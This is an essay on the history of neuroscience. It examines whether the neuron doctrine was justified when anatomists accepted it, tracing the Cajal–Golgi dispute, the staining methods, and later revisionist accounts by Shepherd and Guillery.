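# Was the Neuron Doctrine Justified When It Was Accepted? Historians' Revisions of the Cajal–Golgi Dispute

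## Two theories of how nerve cells connect

The neuron doctrine is the theory that the nervous system consists of separate cells that meet without fusing. The German anatomist Wilhelm Waldeyer summarised it in 1891 and coined the word "neuron" for the cells. Its rival, the reticular theory, is a family of views on which nerve cells join in one continuous network. Most histories present the dispute as one between the Spaniard Santiago Ramón y Cajal, who argued for separate cells, and the Italian Camillo Golgi, who argued for the network. They shared the Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine in 1906 and contradicted each other in lectures on successive days.

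A nerve cell has a body, which contains the nucleus, and two kinds of branches, dendrites and an axon. There are usually several dendrites, which divide like the limbs of a tree and mostly stay near the body. The single axon is thinner and may run a long way, most of a metre in the human leg, before it divides into fine end branches. Many axons also have side branches, called collaterals. Much of the dispute took place before these names were introduced. Golgi wrote of "protoplasmic" and "nervous" prolongations; the Swiss anatomists Wilhelm His and Albert von Kölliker introduced "dendrite" in 1889 and "axon" in 1896, respectively, according to Bentivoglio, Cotrufo and colleagues (2019), in *The Original Histological Slides of Camillo Golgi and His Discoveries*.

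### Why nerve tissue was the hard case

In 1838 and 1839 the botanist Matthias Schleiden and the physiologist Theodor Schwann proposed that plants and animals consist of cells. In the 1850s Robert Remak and Rudolf Virchow added that every cell arises from an earlier cell. Waldeyer's summary came some fifty years after the beginnings of this cell theory. Tixier-Vidal (2010), in *De la théorie cellulaire à la théorie neuronale*, attributes the delay partly to nerve tissue itself, which was harder to study under the microscope than any other tissue because of its chemistry and the shapes of its cells.

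A nerve cell is harder to draw whole than a liver cell, because its branches run out of any thin slice and tangle with those of thousands of neighbours. The usual stains of the mid-nineteenth century, carmine and haematoxylin, coloured all the cells at once. Thick slices were therefore unreadable, and microscopists had to cut slices only two or three thousandths of a millimetre thick, which a branch leaves almost as soon as it enters. Otto Deiters avoided this problem by using a needle to tease single cells out of the spinal cord of an ox. His drawings, published in 1865 after his death, show the cell body and both kinds of branch as one piece, and they established that nerve fibres are parts of nerve cells. They could not show how the cells connect, because pulling a cell free of the tissue separates it from whatever its branches touched.

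Cell theory was well established by the 1870s, but whether it extended to the nervous system was still an open question. The theory was a generalisation from tissues whose cells people could see whole, and *Kuhnian revolutions in neuroscience* (2018) points out that anatomists were still debating whether it applied to nervous tissue decades after Schleiden and Schwann. Bock (2013), in *Cajal, Golgi, Nansen, Schäfer and the Neuron Doctrine*, finds it puzzling that anyone could believe in a nerve network when cell theory was already well established, but the belief is less puzzling given this debate.

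Physiologists also had reason to expect continuity. François Magendie had found that the dorsal roots of the spinal cord carry sensory signals and the ventral roots carry motor signals, so something inside the cord had to pass signals from one to the other. By the middle of the century physiologists knew that these signals were electrical, and an unbroken conductor was the obvious way to carry them. Kölliker admitted several times between 1852 and 1863 that he could not see in any slice how nerve fibres related to one another, but he still proposed a continuous network as a hypothesis.

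### Gerlach's network and Golgi's

Joseph von Gerlach, professor of anatomy at Erlangen, turned this expectation into a theory. In May 1872 he published a two-page article on the grey matter of the human cerebrum, where the cell bodies lie. He had improved the carmine stain and introduced gold chloride, and with these he saw a meshwork of fibres that was visible, he wrote, at a magnification of only sixty. He proposed that the finest twigs of the dendrites join to form a net. DeFelipe (2025) explains in *Cajal and the discovery of the Golgi method* that, on this theory, some nerve fibres grow directly from a cell body and others form from the dendritic net. Cells therefore communicate in two ways, through their own axons and through the net from which other axons arise, and a signal never has to cross a gap.

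Historians differ on how much evidence Gerlach had. Tixier-Vidal calls the reticular theory of these years essentially speculative and without rigorous anatomical proof. Bock in effect defends Gerlach as rational because he reported what he saw in his slices. Both can be right, since Gerlach did see a meshwork, but his stains did not show the finest branches, and his claim that its strands were continuous depended on those branches.

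Golgi rejected this network and put another in its place. He found that dendrites end freely, many of them near the surface of the brain or against blood vessels, and so could not form a net at all. His own "diffuse nerve network" consists of fine axon branches. Golgi (1906), in *The neuron doctrine*, his Nobel lecture, lists what goes into it, and the list depends on a distinction he had drawn between two types of nerve cell. In the first type the axon keeps its identity, gives off collaterals and usually continues as a long nerve fibre. In the second type the axon divides again and again until no main stem remains. The network then has four ingredients:

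- collaterals from the axons of first-type cells;
- the entire axons of second-type cells;
- collaterals from nerve fibres on their way to first-type cells;
- many other nerve fibres that divide until they lose their identity, among them the sensory fibres that enter the spinal cord.

In Golgi's account of the spinal cord, a sensory fibre enters through the dorsal root, splits into ever thinner threads and disappears into the network. A motor cell sends its axon out through the ventral root, but on the way the axon gives off collaterals that join the same network. Signals pass from sensory fibres to motor cells through this network, and no sensory fibre has its own separate connection to a particular motor cell.

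Golgi was less committed to literal fusion than textbooks suggest. He reported that some fibres in the spinal cord join into a closed lattice, but he also held that fibres lying so close together, without insulation, could pass impulses to one another whether or not they were fused. He would not give up the view that the network made the nervous system anatomically and functionally continuous, or that nerve cells act in groups.

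Golgi and Cajal disagreed about less than the contrast between "cells" and "network" suggests. DeFelipe notes that Cajal's first paper on the subject confirmed Golgi's observation that dendrites end freely, and proposed that axons and their branches do too. Their anatomical disagreement was about whether the ends of axons are free or join in a network.

### The black reaction

Cajal and Golgi used the same stain, which Golgi devised in 1873 in a makeshift laboratory in his kitchen at Abbiategrasso, near Milan, where he was chief physician of a hospital for the chronically ill. A block of brain soaks in potassium dichromate, which hardens it, for a day to seven weeks or more, and then in a weak solution of silver nitrate. The two salts react to form silver chromate, which fills some of the cells and their branches, turning them black against a pale yellow background. Bock puts the share of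 blackened cells at 1 to 5 per cent. Because the rest stay invisible, the slice can be thick (some of Golgi's surviving ones exceed 0.15 millimetres), and an observer can follow one cell's branches a long way by adjusting the focus. Contemporaries criticised the method as unreliable, but Thomson (2021), in *Circuits and Synapses*, considers this lucky, because individual cells would be impossible to distinguish if they all stained equally. No one has explained why silver chromate fills some cells and not others, but the selection appears to be random.

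### What the doctrine contains

Waldeyer had not investigated the connections between nerve cells himself, but he reviewed the work of those who had in six articles in a German medical weekly between October and December 1891. In the last article, he drew the conclusion for which he became known, that the nervous system consists of "innumerable nerve units (neurons) which are anatomically and genetically independent of each other" (as translated in Bock). "Genetically" here refers to origin in the embryo. Each unit has three parts: the cell body, the nerve fibre and the fibre's terminal branches.

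That sentence contains less than the doctrine that went into the textbooks. Golgi, who opposed the doctrine, observed that the sentence leaves out independence of function, though Waldeyer came nearer to the idea at the end of the same work. Golgi also noted that other scholars soon added further propositions. In 1994 the neuroanatomist Edward Jones drew on Waldeyer's material and on contributions made almost immediately afterwards to restate the doctrine as four claims: the neuron is the structural, embryological, functional and trophic (nutritive) unit of the nervous system. Splitting the structural claim into its two halves gives five claims to test.

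1. **One cell in origin.** Each neuron, with all its branches, grows out of a single embryonic cell.
2. **One cell in the adult.** The body, dendrites and axon of a mature neuron still make up one cell.
3. **Contact without fusion.** Neurons touch or nearly touch, and their substance does not run together. Cajal (1906), in *The structure and connexions of neurons*, his own Nobel lecture, described them as "in contiguity but not in continuity".
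4. **Functional unit.** The single neuron is the element out of which the working of the nervous system is composed.
5. **Nutritive unit.** A neuron's branches depend on its own cell body for survival, so that damage to one neuron need not destroy its neighbours.

Some of these claims could be true while others are false. If cells that start out separate in the embryo later fused, the first claim would be true and the third false. If cells touched without fusing but functioned only in groups, the third would be true and the fourth false. Evidence for one claim is therefore not automatically evidence for the rest. The claims also do not all follow from cell theory. The anatomist R. W. Guillery argues in *Relating the neuron doctrine to the cell theory* (2007) that the doctrine goes further than cell theory, and that many of its additions no longer hold.

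A sixth claim, dynamic polarization, often accompanies these five. This rule, due to the Belgian anatomist Arthur van Gehuchten and to Cajal, holds that signals enter a neuron by the dendrites and cell body and leave by the axon. Neurons could be separate cells without obeying it. Waldeyer's 1891 text contains no such general rule, and he allowed that sensory impulses might travel either way along the fibre. Golgi disputed the rule but said it was not an essential part of the neuron theory. Cajal presented the direction of conduction as a postulate that followed from the anatomy, and conceded in the same lecture that critics had contested some of the physiological inferences. A failure of dynamic polarization would therefore not by itself refute the other five claims, which would need separate examination.

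### Dates

Most of the following dates are in Bock's history; Bentivoglio and colleagues, DeFelipe and Tixier-Vidal supply the others.

- **1872:** Gerlach publishes his account of a continuous nerve network.
- **1873:** Golgi announces the black reaction.
- **1877:** Edward Schäfer, in London, finds that the nerve fibres of jellyfish are nowhere continuous with one another.
- **1885:** Golgi collects a decade of work with his stain in a monograph.
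- **1886:** His reports that the nervous system of the early human embryo is a mass of independent cells.
- **1887:** August Forel in Zurich and Fridtjof Nansen in Bergen, working separately, reject the network.
- **1887:** Cajal first sees the black reaction, by his own account; a slide with his handwriting bears the date 1886.
- **1888:** Cajal publishes his study of the bird cerebellum.
- **1889:** Cajal shows his slides in Berlin and wins over Kölliker.
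- **1891:** Golgi publishes a paper devoted to the diffuse nerve network; Waldeyer names the neuron.
- **1897:** Charles Sherrington introduces the term "synapse" for the junction between two nerve cells.
- **1906:** Golgi attacks the neuron doctrine in his Nobel lecture on 11 December; Cajal defends it the next day.
- **1933:** Cajal publishes his last defence of the doctrine, a year before his death.
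- **1955:** Sanford Palay and George Palade publish electron microscope pictures of a gap between nerve cells.

### Truth, support and the revisionists

Golgi recalled in 1906 that the doctrine had entered science "by almost unanimous approval". The last entry in the list, which many accounts treat as the end of the argument, came more than sixty years after Waldeyer's articles. It bears on whether nerve cells are separate, but not on whether anatomists in the 1890s had good reason to think so, because none of them had seen it. People can hold true beliefs on poor evidence and false ones on good evidence, so whether the doctrine was well supported when scientists accepted it depends on what the methods of the time could reveal. For the same reason, an exception found in 1960 does not show that the doctrine's supporters were careless in 1891.

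Historians who have revised the traditional story of Cajal's victory make claims of very different strength that need to be kept apart. The weak claim is that the discovery was collective and slow. Bock, for example, lists researchers who doubted the network theory before Cajal and estimates that validating the neuron doctrine took many scientists about fifty years. This claim does not undermine the early evidence for the doctrine. If anything, it strengthens that evidence, because His, Forel and Nansen reached similar conclusions from different tissues using different techniques.

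The middle thesis is that some parts of the doctrine had not been shown when scientists accepted it. This thesis could be true of one of the five claims, such as contact without fusion, and false of another, such as the unity of the adult cell. Anyone who asserts it therefore needs to say which claims lacked enough evidence, and when.

According to the strong thesis, acceptance of the neuron doctrine as a whole lacked adequate justification. Some readers infer this directly from the middle thesis, but the step needs an argument, because a theory can deserve acceptance while one of its parts is still in doubt. Whether it does depends on how central that part is and on what accepting the theory meant. An anatomist who believed all five claims outright needed more evidence than one who adopted the neuron as a working framework for organising research while the junctions could not yet be seen.

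## The traditional account: Cajal's evidence and his vindication

On the traditional account, anatomists were right to accept the neuron doctrine because Cajal had shown it was true. He made Golgi's stain reliable enough to show where axons end, found free endings in every part of the nervous system he examined, and showed his slides to Germany's leading anatomists, who changed their minds. De Carlos and Borrell (2007), for example, write in *A historical reflection of the contributions of Cajal and Golgi* that His, Nansen and Forel had suggested that the neuron is an individual cell but "had never demonstrated it", and that Cajal supplied the demonstration. On this view, the electron microscope only confirmed in the 1950s what a careful observer could already have concluded in 1889.

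### Making the endings visible

Golgi and Cajal disagreed about how axons end, and the black reaction was poorly suited to settling the question in adult brains. Adult axons are so long and bushy that even a thick slice cuts most of their branches short. Many are also sheathed in myelin, a fatty insulation that keeps the silver out.

Cajal learned the stain from Luis Simarro, a Madrid psychiatrist with a laboratory in his house, and began to alter it. His best-known change was double impregnation. According to Bock, a block of tissue that had already been through the usual baths spent another day or two in potassium dichromate mixed with osmic acid, then went back into the silver for 24 hours. Cajal also adjusted the soaking time to the brain region and the animal's species and age. De Carlos and Borrell note that an observer who loses a branch at the edge of one thick slice can find it again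 in the next.

Cajal gave more credit to his choice of animals. In *Recuerdos de mi vida*, the second volume of his autobiography, Ramón y Cajal (1917) compares the grey matter to a forest so dense that trunks, branches and leaves touch everywhere. His predecessors had studied the full-grown forest, but he decided to study it in the nursery, using the embryos of birds and mammals. Their cells are small enough to fit whole into one slice, myelin has not yet formed, and the stain takes more reliably. De Castro (2019) points out in *Cajal and the Spanish Neurological School* that young tissue also has fewer cells, with simpler branches. Cajal called the idea of using embryos plain common sense. He learned years later that Golgi had already tried the stain on them, with some excellent results, but had not persisted.

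An embryo shows only where an axon ends at that age, and the tip might later fuse with the cell it has reached. But Cajal began his work on the cerebellum with adult birds as well as young ones. The standard bibliography of medical history, Garrison, Morton and Norman's *An Interactive Annotated World Bibliography of Printed and Digital Works*, credits his first paper on the cerebellum with demonstrating contact in the adult nervous system.

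### Baskets and climbing fibres

The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, has a regular layered structure. Its most conspicuous cells, the Purkinje cells, stand in a single row and send their dendrites up into an outer layer that also contains small star-shaped cells. Below the row is a layer of tiny granule cells, and below that is the white matter, through which fibres arrive from elsewhere.

In a May 1888 paper, Cajal described the axons of the star-shaped cells. Each axon runs in an arc across the fold of the cerebellum and sends down branches that thicken as they descend. Every branch ends in a tassel of twigs pressed against the body of a Purkinje cell, and the tassels together form a nest, or basket, around it. Cajal held that no one before him had described how a nerve fibre really ends in grey matter. Garrison and colleagues list the paper as "the foundational article of modern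 cellular neuroscience".

The climbing fibres followed in August. These thick fibres come up from the white matter and cross the granule layer without branching. When a fibre reaches a Purkinje cell, it runs along the cell body and up the main trunk of the dendrites, then divides into winding strands that follow the larger branches, as ivy follows the limbs of a tree. Cajal could trace the fibre to its end but was less sure where it began, and in 1906 he still called its cells of origin puzzling. He regarded the ending as conclusive proof that nerve impulses pass by contact.

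Cajal thought that baskets and climbing plexuses would be incomprehensible if nerve cells were continuous. A single junction would then be enough to carry the signal, and a fibre that clings to a dendrite along much of its length would have no obvious use. But a large area of contact is an advantage if the signal has to pass from one surface to another, and these structures make sense as ways to secure and enlarge that contact.

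This argument infers what a structure is for from its shape, and the same shape can fit other explanations. A network could join at many points as well as at one, and Golgi disputed what the baskets showed. Still, the argument depends less than direct observation of free tips does on the last thousandth of a millimetre of the axon, where the stain was least reliable. A stain that stopped short could make any axon look as if it ended freely, but it could not easily produce baskets of the same form around the same kind of cell in one animal after another.

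The endings also showed which parts of the cells met. Forel had supposed that the branches of nerve cells touch like the crowns of trees in a wood. Cajal objected that if any branch could touch any other, signals could go anywhere, and Forel's view would differ little from the network theory. In the cerebellum he found axon endings against cell bodies and dendrites, but not against other axon endings. Signals therefore had definite routes, which physiologists needed in order to explain reflexes and the localisation of functions in the brain.

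He condensed all this into four laws, of which two are anatomical and two are physiological inferences from them:

1. The branches of every axon end freely in the grey matter.
2. They lie closely against the bodies and dendrites of other nerve cells.
3. Cell bodies and dendrites therefore take part in conduction, whereas Golgi thought that they only nourished the cell.
4. The impulse passes by contact, or by something like the induction between two electric coils.

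Cajal had drawn all four laws from the cerebellum and needed to find out whether they held elsewhere. In the retina of birds, also in 1888, he found that the light-sensitive cells end freely against a second row of cells. These meet a third row at several distinct levels, whereas Tartuferi had described a diffuse net there in the retina of mammals. In 1889 Cajal turned to the spinal cord. He found that each sensory fibre forks on entering the cord into a rising and a descending branch, and that both give off collaterals. The longest collaterals cross almost all of the grey matter and end in nests around the motor cells. Cajal thus described a reflex path in place of Golgi's common network, and any anatomist with a good slide could look for the parts he named.

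A good slide was important because the drawings alone could mislead. In a 1927 letter to a pupil, printed by De Carlos and Borrell, Cajal explained that he copied each cell exactly but combined cells from several slices of the same region in one picture. Otherwise, he wrote, his book on the nerve centres would have needed more than 3,000 figures. Golgi and others also combined cells in this way. Because the stain blackens so few cells, it must seldom blacken both cells at a junction, so a drawing of two complete cells meeting may show a contact that no one saw in a single slice.

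### Berlin, October 1889

Cajal published these findings in a journal that he founded, paid for and at first wrote all of himself. He printed 60 copies, almost all for scientists abroad, but few responded. Papers that reached him in 1889 did not mention his work or mentioned it only in passing, and he concluded from the German journals that most histologists had not read him. He had his main papers translated into French for those journals and joined the German Anatomical Society, which was to meet in Berlin that October. His university refused to pay for the journey, so he used his savings.

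By his own account, Cajal arrived early at the demonstration room, unpacked his slides and set up his own Zeiss microscope alongside two or three borrowed ones. He focused them on the cerebellum, the retina and the spinal cord and began to explain the slides in bad French. Only a few visitors came, among them His, Waldeyer, the Swedish anatomist Gustaf Retzius and Kölliker, and they were more sceptical than curious. As they looked at the baskets, the climbing fibres and the forked sensory roots, their frowns disappeared. They told him they had tried Golgi's method repeatedly and failed, and he explained his technique in detail. Kölliker drove him to his hotel, introduced him to colleagues and promised to make his "discovery" of Cajal known in Germany.

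Cajal wrote this more than twenty-five years later, and some historians have doubted it, but Kölliker's and Van Gehuchten's recollections agree with his on the essentials. The anatomist Pedro Mestres-Ventura examines the historians' doubts in a chapter of Porras Gallo and Báguena (2019), *Honoring Santiago Ramón y Cajal (1852-1934), ‘an exemplary man’*. The sceptics point out that Kölliker's memoirs of 1899 mention no great enthusiasm. But Kölliker did call the slides excellent there, especially those of the spinal cord, and recalled thinking it important to introduce Cajal to the German anatomists. Van Gehuchten, who was there, remembered Cajal standing alone among incredulous smiles until he pulled Kölliker into a corner to look through the microscope.

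"Conversion" may still be too strong a word for Kölliker's change of view. He had worked with the black reaction before he met Cajal, and Mestres-Ventura cites a May 1887 letter to Golgi in which Kölliker said he did not fully accept Golgi's conclusions about the network. Kölliker therefore had doubts before Cajal persuaded him, but they did not commit him to free endings, and Cajal may well have supplied the evidence that decided him.

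After Berlin, Kölliker repeated the work in Würzburg with Cajal's technique, and from 1890 he published a series of studies of the cerebellum, spinal cord and other regions that confirmed and extended Cajal's findings. He also learned Spanish, at about seventy, to read the original papers. His studies count for more than his reaction in Berlin because he had checked the observations himself, despite having once favoured a network and being a close friend of Golgi's. They showed that another expert could reproduce Cajal's findings, but they could not rule out errors caused by the stain itself.

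The most striking of the early honours that followed was the Royal Society's invitation to lecture in London in March 1894, which De Carlos and Molnár (2019) describe in *Cajal’s Interactions with Sherrington and the Croonian Lecture*. Sherrington had photographs of the slides ready for projection. At the dinner Michael Foster, the Society's secretary, said that Cajal had turned the impenetrable forest of the nervous system into a well-kept park.

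### The case in the Nobel lecture

Cajal gave his fullest public defence of the doctrine in his Nobel lecture in Stockholm, *The structure and connexions of neurons* (1906). He relied heavily on the agreement between stains. Golgi's method and Paul Ehrlich's methylene blue, a dye rather than a metal salt, had given the same picture in every nerve centre. The histologist Dogiel and Cajal had both seen the baskets with methylene blue, and more recently Cajal and others had seen them with stains for neurofibrils, the fine threads inside nerve cells. With one of these stains, his own "reduced silver" method, Cajal had also found where the collaterals of Purkinje axons end after turning back towards the outer layer, a question he had failed to answer for years. In the cerebellum of dogs and humans, he saw them end in minute rings on the surface of Purkinje dendrites.

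Agreement of this kind is good evidence to the extent that the methods fail for different reasons. If silver chromate stopped short of a fibre's true end, there was no particular reason to expect methylene blue to stop at the same place. The agreement was weaker evidence against connections too fine for any of the stains, or the light microscope, to reveal.

Cajal then argued from the absence of contrary evidence, saying that in twenty-five years of work he had never met a single fact against his view. The figure is high, since by his own account he first saw the black reaction in 1887. He had searched for fusions with his opponents' stains as well as his own, and had found none that showed "as clearly and sharply as the free endings".

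Held, Holmgren and Wolff had recently reported fusions between nerve cells, describing neurofibrils that ran from the terminal boutons, the swellings at the ends of axon branches, into the next cell. Cajal attributed these reports to accidental images too unclear to support the conclusion. He added that any real unions were accidents or deformities, of almost no weight against the enormous number of free endings. This argument made the doctrine hard to refute with isolated cases. It was also reasonable up to a point, since a rare abnormality would not show how the nervous system is normally built. But the ratio of free endings to fusions is informative only if the stains would have shown fusions as readily as free endings, and Cajal did not establish that.

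He spent much of the lecture on a different challenge. Opponents had revived the theory that an axon forms from a chain of fused cells and only later joins a nerve cell. If they were right, a neuron with its axon would not have grown from a single cell. To test this, Cajal cut the sciatic nerve of young rabbits, cats and dogs, killed the animals three days later and stained the stump still connected to the spinal cord. Many of the cut fibres had sprouted. In each, the old stretch with its myelin sheath continued without a break into a thinner, paler new stretch, which pushed into the scar and ended in a swelling. The sprouting began before the sheath cells, which opponents thought formed the chain, had started to multiply.

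The chain theorists had one impressive experiment in their favour, in which they cut a nerve and placed an obstacle between the two ends. After three or four months, the far piece sometimes contained new fibres, although nothing visible connected it to the near one. Cajal and the Romanian neurologist Marinesco examined the tissue in between with the reduced silver stain and found many fine fibres without myelin, which had grown around the obstacle by long detours. Earlier investigators had missed them because their stains did not colour such fibres.

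This was some of the best evidence in the lecture, and it supported the claim that each axon grows out of one cell, but it didn't directly address whether the axon's far end later fuses with another cell. It also illustrated a risk in Cajal's own position. His opponents had assumed that fibres were absent because none were stained, and a critic could ask whether he was assuming that fusions were absent because he saw none.

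Cajal saw the difficulty, at least in part. He said that his conception of the form of nerve cells and their relations to one another, which rested on the methods of Golgi and Ehrlich, "can be considered definitive". Later in the same lecture he granted that "our assertion can go no further than the revelations of contemporary methods". He allowed that some future stain might reveal closer connections between neurons that now seemed only to touch, perhaps a system of filaments binding them as creepers bind the trees of a tropical forest. He saw no reason for scepticism, because several methods agreed, and he expected future science to add to the present facts without overturning them.

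The two statements are hard to reconcile. If "definitive" covers only what the stains showed, that axon branches run to other cells and appear to end there, Cajal could consistently leave the finer structure open, and his confidence was well founded. But he had also said that the cells are contiguous and not continuous, which binding filaments of the kind he imagined could make false. If "definitive" covers that claim too, his confidence went beyond the limit he set himself.

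### How the heroic story was made

Cajal was the first to tell the story as a drama. He wrote the second volume of his autobiography in 1915 and 1916 to describe how he had set out to create a Spanish histology in the face of indifference, and he hoped it would be instructive. In his account, the new truth came to him in 1888 "like a revelation" after two years of groping. He called the network theory "the formidable enemy" and wrote that only two solitary men, His and Forel, had opposed it, without the facts to refute it. He does not mention Nansen among these early opponents, although Nansen had also rejected the network. Bock quotes Cajal's tart remark that Waldeyer had merely written a popular review of Cajal's work and invented a word.

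Cajal's memory was not always reliable. He recalled passing through Pavia on the way home from Berlin and missing Golgi, who was in Rome on his duties as a senator, but Golgi did not become a senator until 1900. Such errors do not affect Cajal's anatomical findings, but they are a reason to check his narrative against other witnesses, as Mestres-Ventura did for Berlin. The English translation, *Recollections of my life*, appeared in 1937 and in paperback in 1989, so his account has long reached people who would never read the 1888 papers. The publisher's introduction to an online excerpt, *‘Goodbye to my dreams of being an artist’*, still describes him as a man who rose from the humblest beginnings to become, arguably, the founder of neuroscience.

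Cajal's admirers built institutions around the story. In April 1947 fourteen American neuroanatomists formed the Cajal Club, whose original covenant made reverence for Cajal its main aim. The club has since grown to more than 500 members, and in 2006 it met in Stockholm to mark the centenary of the prize. Bock found that articles published for the centenary concentrated on Cajal. One introduced it as the centenary of Cajal's award, without saying that Golgi had shared the prize, and mentioned Golgi only later, as the inventor of the stain. Several of the writers who tell the story today work at the Instituto Cajal in Madrid, which keeps Cajal's slides and drawings. One of them, De Castro, calls Cajal's project "one of the last truly epic endeavors in Modern History".

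The Nobel Prize was not a judgement in Cajal's favour, although later writers have treated it as one. Mörner (1906), the rector of the Karolinska Institute, presented the prize. In *Award ceremony speech*, he praised Golgi as the pioneer of modern research into the nervous system and Cajal as the man who had given that research its present form, but he did not choose between the neuron theory and the network theory.

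The heroic story is right about a good deal. Cajal turned an erratic stain into one that others could use, and he replaced a general suspicion that nerve cells are separate with specific claims about which fibre ends on which part of which cell. Those claims held up when people with no stake in his success repeated his observations. Some of his slides still exist, and de Castro reproduces a modern photograph of one that shows a climbing fibre ending freely on a Purkinje cell.

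The traditional account is less reliable about how much Cajal did alone. The historian José María López Piñero complained of the "false mythification" that accompanies every Cajal anniversary, including the idea that he came from a scientific desert. Simarro had spent five years in Paris laboratories before he showed Cajal the black reaction, and he was one of a well-informed group of Spanish microscopists. The account also tends to credit Golgi only with inventing the stain, although, as Mestres-Ventura notes, he had described axon collaterals in the spinal cord ten years before Cajal claimed their discovery in a German journal in 1890.

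The traditional account also treats evidence from different years as if it had all been available at once. Cajal wrote of Golgi's Nobel lecture that such a defence of the network "could be excused in 1886", before the basic facts about how nerve cells connect were known, but not twenty years later. He thus implied that his own work of 1888 and 1889 had removed the excuse. But much of his own lecture concerned the reduced silver stain and experiments on cut nerves, which were only a few years old in 1906 and so could not have been reasons for accepting the doctrine in 1891.

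## The revisionist account of Guillery and Shepherd

Two of the writers who revised the traditional account, Gordon Shepherd and R. W. Guillery, were neuroscientists. Shepherd, of Yale, worked on the circuits of the olfactory system. Guillery, an anatomist, was a colleague in London of some of the people who took early electron microscope pictures of the junctions between nerve cells. Their statements do not support the conclusion, which some readers draw from them, that anatomists accepted the neuron doctrine without adequate justification. Shepherd mainly revises the account of who supplied the evidence. Guillery reconsiders which parts of the doctrine the evidence supported, and discusses accurate observations that the doctrine's supporters rejected.

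### Shepherd's many discoverers

Shepherd went back to the original papers for his 1991 history, published a century after Waldeyer's articles. He found that the evidence came from many more people than the traditional account names. The anniversary edition, Shepherd (2015), *Foundations of the Neuron Doctrine*, has twenty chapters, and the first on Cajal is the tenth. Earlier chapters cover cell theory, the growing support for a network, Golgi's stain, Sigmund Freud's nerve cell studies, and the work of His, Forel and Nansen. The chapter on the doctrine itself is the fourteenth, and "Forging a Consensus" is the eighteenth.

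This is the weak thesis, and Bock reached much the same view. It takes little away from Cajal, whom the publisher's description of Shepherd's book calls "the leading figure of the time". The description also says that the studies with Golgi's stain provided "strong evidence" that nerve cells interact as individual units, which is unlikely wording from someone who thought the doctrine's acceptance unjustified. Mitchell Glickstein of University College London, who reviewed the book for *Medical History* in 1992, read it as a balanced history of the evidence, ending in the doctrine's "final triumph" in Cajal's hands, and not as an attack on the doctrine. He found its treatment of the network theorists particularly helpful.

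Shepherd rates the work done before Cajal more highly than De Carlos and Borrell do. In *A Neuron Theory Begins to Take Form*, a chapter on His, Forel and Nansen, Shepherd (1991) calls the statements of His and Forel "definitive" and credits all three men with turning the subject away from "unseen networks". "Definitive" seems too strong, at least for His, whose embryos showed that nerve cells start out separate but not what happens to them later. But "unseen" is fair, since no stain had shown that the networks' finest strands were continuous. If Shepherd is right, the network theorists of the 1880s had gone at least as far beyond what their slides showed as their critics had.

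Shepherd's more radical claims are about the present. According to the publisher's description, work in the 1950s "appeared resoundingly to confirm" the doctrine, but recent studies have found so much complexity that the debate over neuron versus network is returning. He therefore suggests revising the concept of the neuron, but this does not imply that anatomists in 1891 should have believed something else.

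### What Guillery says the doctrine adds to cell theory

In *Relating the neuron doctrine to the cell theory*, Guillery argues that the neuron doctrine contains a good deal more than cell theory applied to the nervous system, though people often describe it that way. Cell theory does not require each cell to work as a unit by itself or to pass signals in one direction. It does not even require cells to stay separate. Many cells fuse to form a skeletal muscle fibre, and no one thinks this refutes cell theory. The doctrine's extra claims about nerve cells therefore need their own evidence. They include two that Golgi listed in his Nobel lecture: that neurons communicate only by casual contact and that there is scarcely any nervous tissue apart from neurons.

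How much the doctrine adds depends on how it is defined. McGuire (2025), in *Thinking About Neuron Doctrines*, quotes Guillery's 2005 definition, in which nerve cells are polarized structures that meet at specialised junctions and form the developmental, functional, structural and trophic units of the nervous system. This definition includes dynamic polarization, which Waldeyer's 1891 summary did not. A doctrine that makes more claims can fail in more ways, so some of Guillery's criticism depends on his choice of definition.

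He concludes that, on today's evidence, the doctrine "can no longer be defended" in many instances where it goes beyond cell theory, and that it does not accurately describe nerve cells in general. In the same paper he calls it a powerful tool for analysing the brain's pathways, especially the long ones.

The neuron doctrine could be useful for tracing long pathways without being accurate in every respect. An anatomist cuts a bundle of fibres, waits for the severed axons to degenerate and then looks for the remains under a microscope. If each axon belongs to one cell and depends on that cell's body, the degeneration should run to the end of the axon and stop there, so the last traces mark the place where the signal passes to another cell. E. C. Hoff used this method in Oxford in 1932 to study axon endings in the spinal cord. Whether some dendrites also send signals makes little difference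 for this purpose, but it matters much more in small local circuits such as those of the retina, where some contacts do not run from axon to dendrite.

### The crowded motor neuron

Guillery's best historical example comes from his 2000 appreciation of the microscopist George Gray. It concerns the motor neurons of the spinal cord, large cells in the ventral grey matter whose axons run to the muscles. Hans Held in 1897 and L. Auerbach in 1898 drew these cells densely covered with axon terminals. Cajal's reduced silver stain showed far fewer terminals, scattered over the cell, and Hoff saw the same with silver in 1932.

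Supporters of the doctrine dismissed the crowded drawings as artefacts of the way Held and Auerbach had processed the tissue. Guillery cites Cajal's last defence of the doctrine as evidence of this, and names J. Z. Young, of University College London, among those who shared the opinion. Not everyone agreed. *A Morphological Study of Interneuronal Connections*, a McGill thesis based on research in 1934 and 1935, lists Held and Auerbach beside Cajal among those whose discoveries had advanced the subject.

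Held was a capable observer. *Kuhnian revolutions in neuroscience* credits him with identifying the calyx synapse, an unusually large ending in the auditory pathway. But he was also a reticularist, and anatomists who rejected his theory may have found it easy to reject his drawings too, even though a motor neuron could have thousands of terminals on its surface without being fused with any of them.

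In 1956 Ralph Wyckoff and Young published electron micrographs of the same kind of cell. The pictures were poor by the standard Palay and Palade had set the year before, but they showed a dense covering of terminals, which helped to confirm what Held and Auerbach had drawn. Young had earlier taken this covering for an artefact.

Keith Richardson, the histologist in Young's department, then went back to the light microscope and saw the dense covering too, using a preparation similar to Auerbach's. An ordinary microscope could therefore have shown the covering earlier with a suitable stain, and the silver method had produced the sparse picture. Someone could have compared the two stains decades earlier, but without the electron microscope it would have been hard to know which was accurate.

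Gray and Guillery worked out in 1961 why reduced silver had missed so many terminals. The stain blackens neurofilaments, the fine threads whose bundles appear under the light microscope as neurofibrils. In some terminals of the spinal cord, the neurofilaments form a ring, which the silver blackens, making the bouton visible. Many other terminals contain no ring, so the silver doesn't show them. Terminals in the cerebral cortex never have one, so the method shows virtually no endings there.

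The method also misled observers about the terminals it did show. The black ring lies some way inside the terminal, and the part of the terminal around it stays colourless. A fairly wide gap therefore appears between the ring and the surface of the next cell, but much of it is the unstained edge of the terminal. Observers who took this gap for the space between two cells were right that the cells are separate, but the image was misleading evidence for it.

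Cajal had used this stain in his Nobel lecture as independent support for the black reaction. The minute rings he reported on the dendrites of Purkinje cells were probably neurofilament rings of the same kind. They marked places where axons ended, so he was right to count them as evidence of endings. But they were poor evidence of how close those endings came to the next cell, and the absence of rings elsewhere did not show that there were no endings there.

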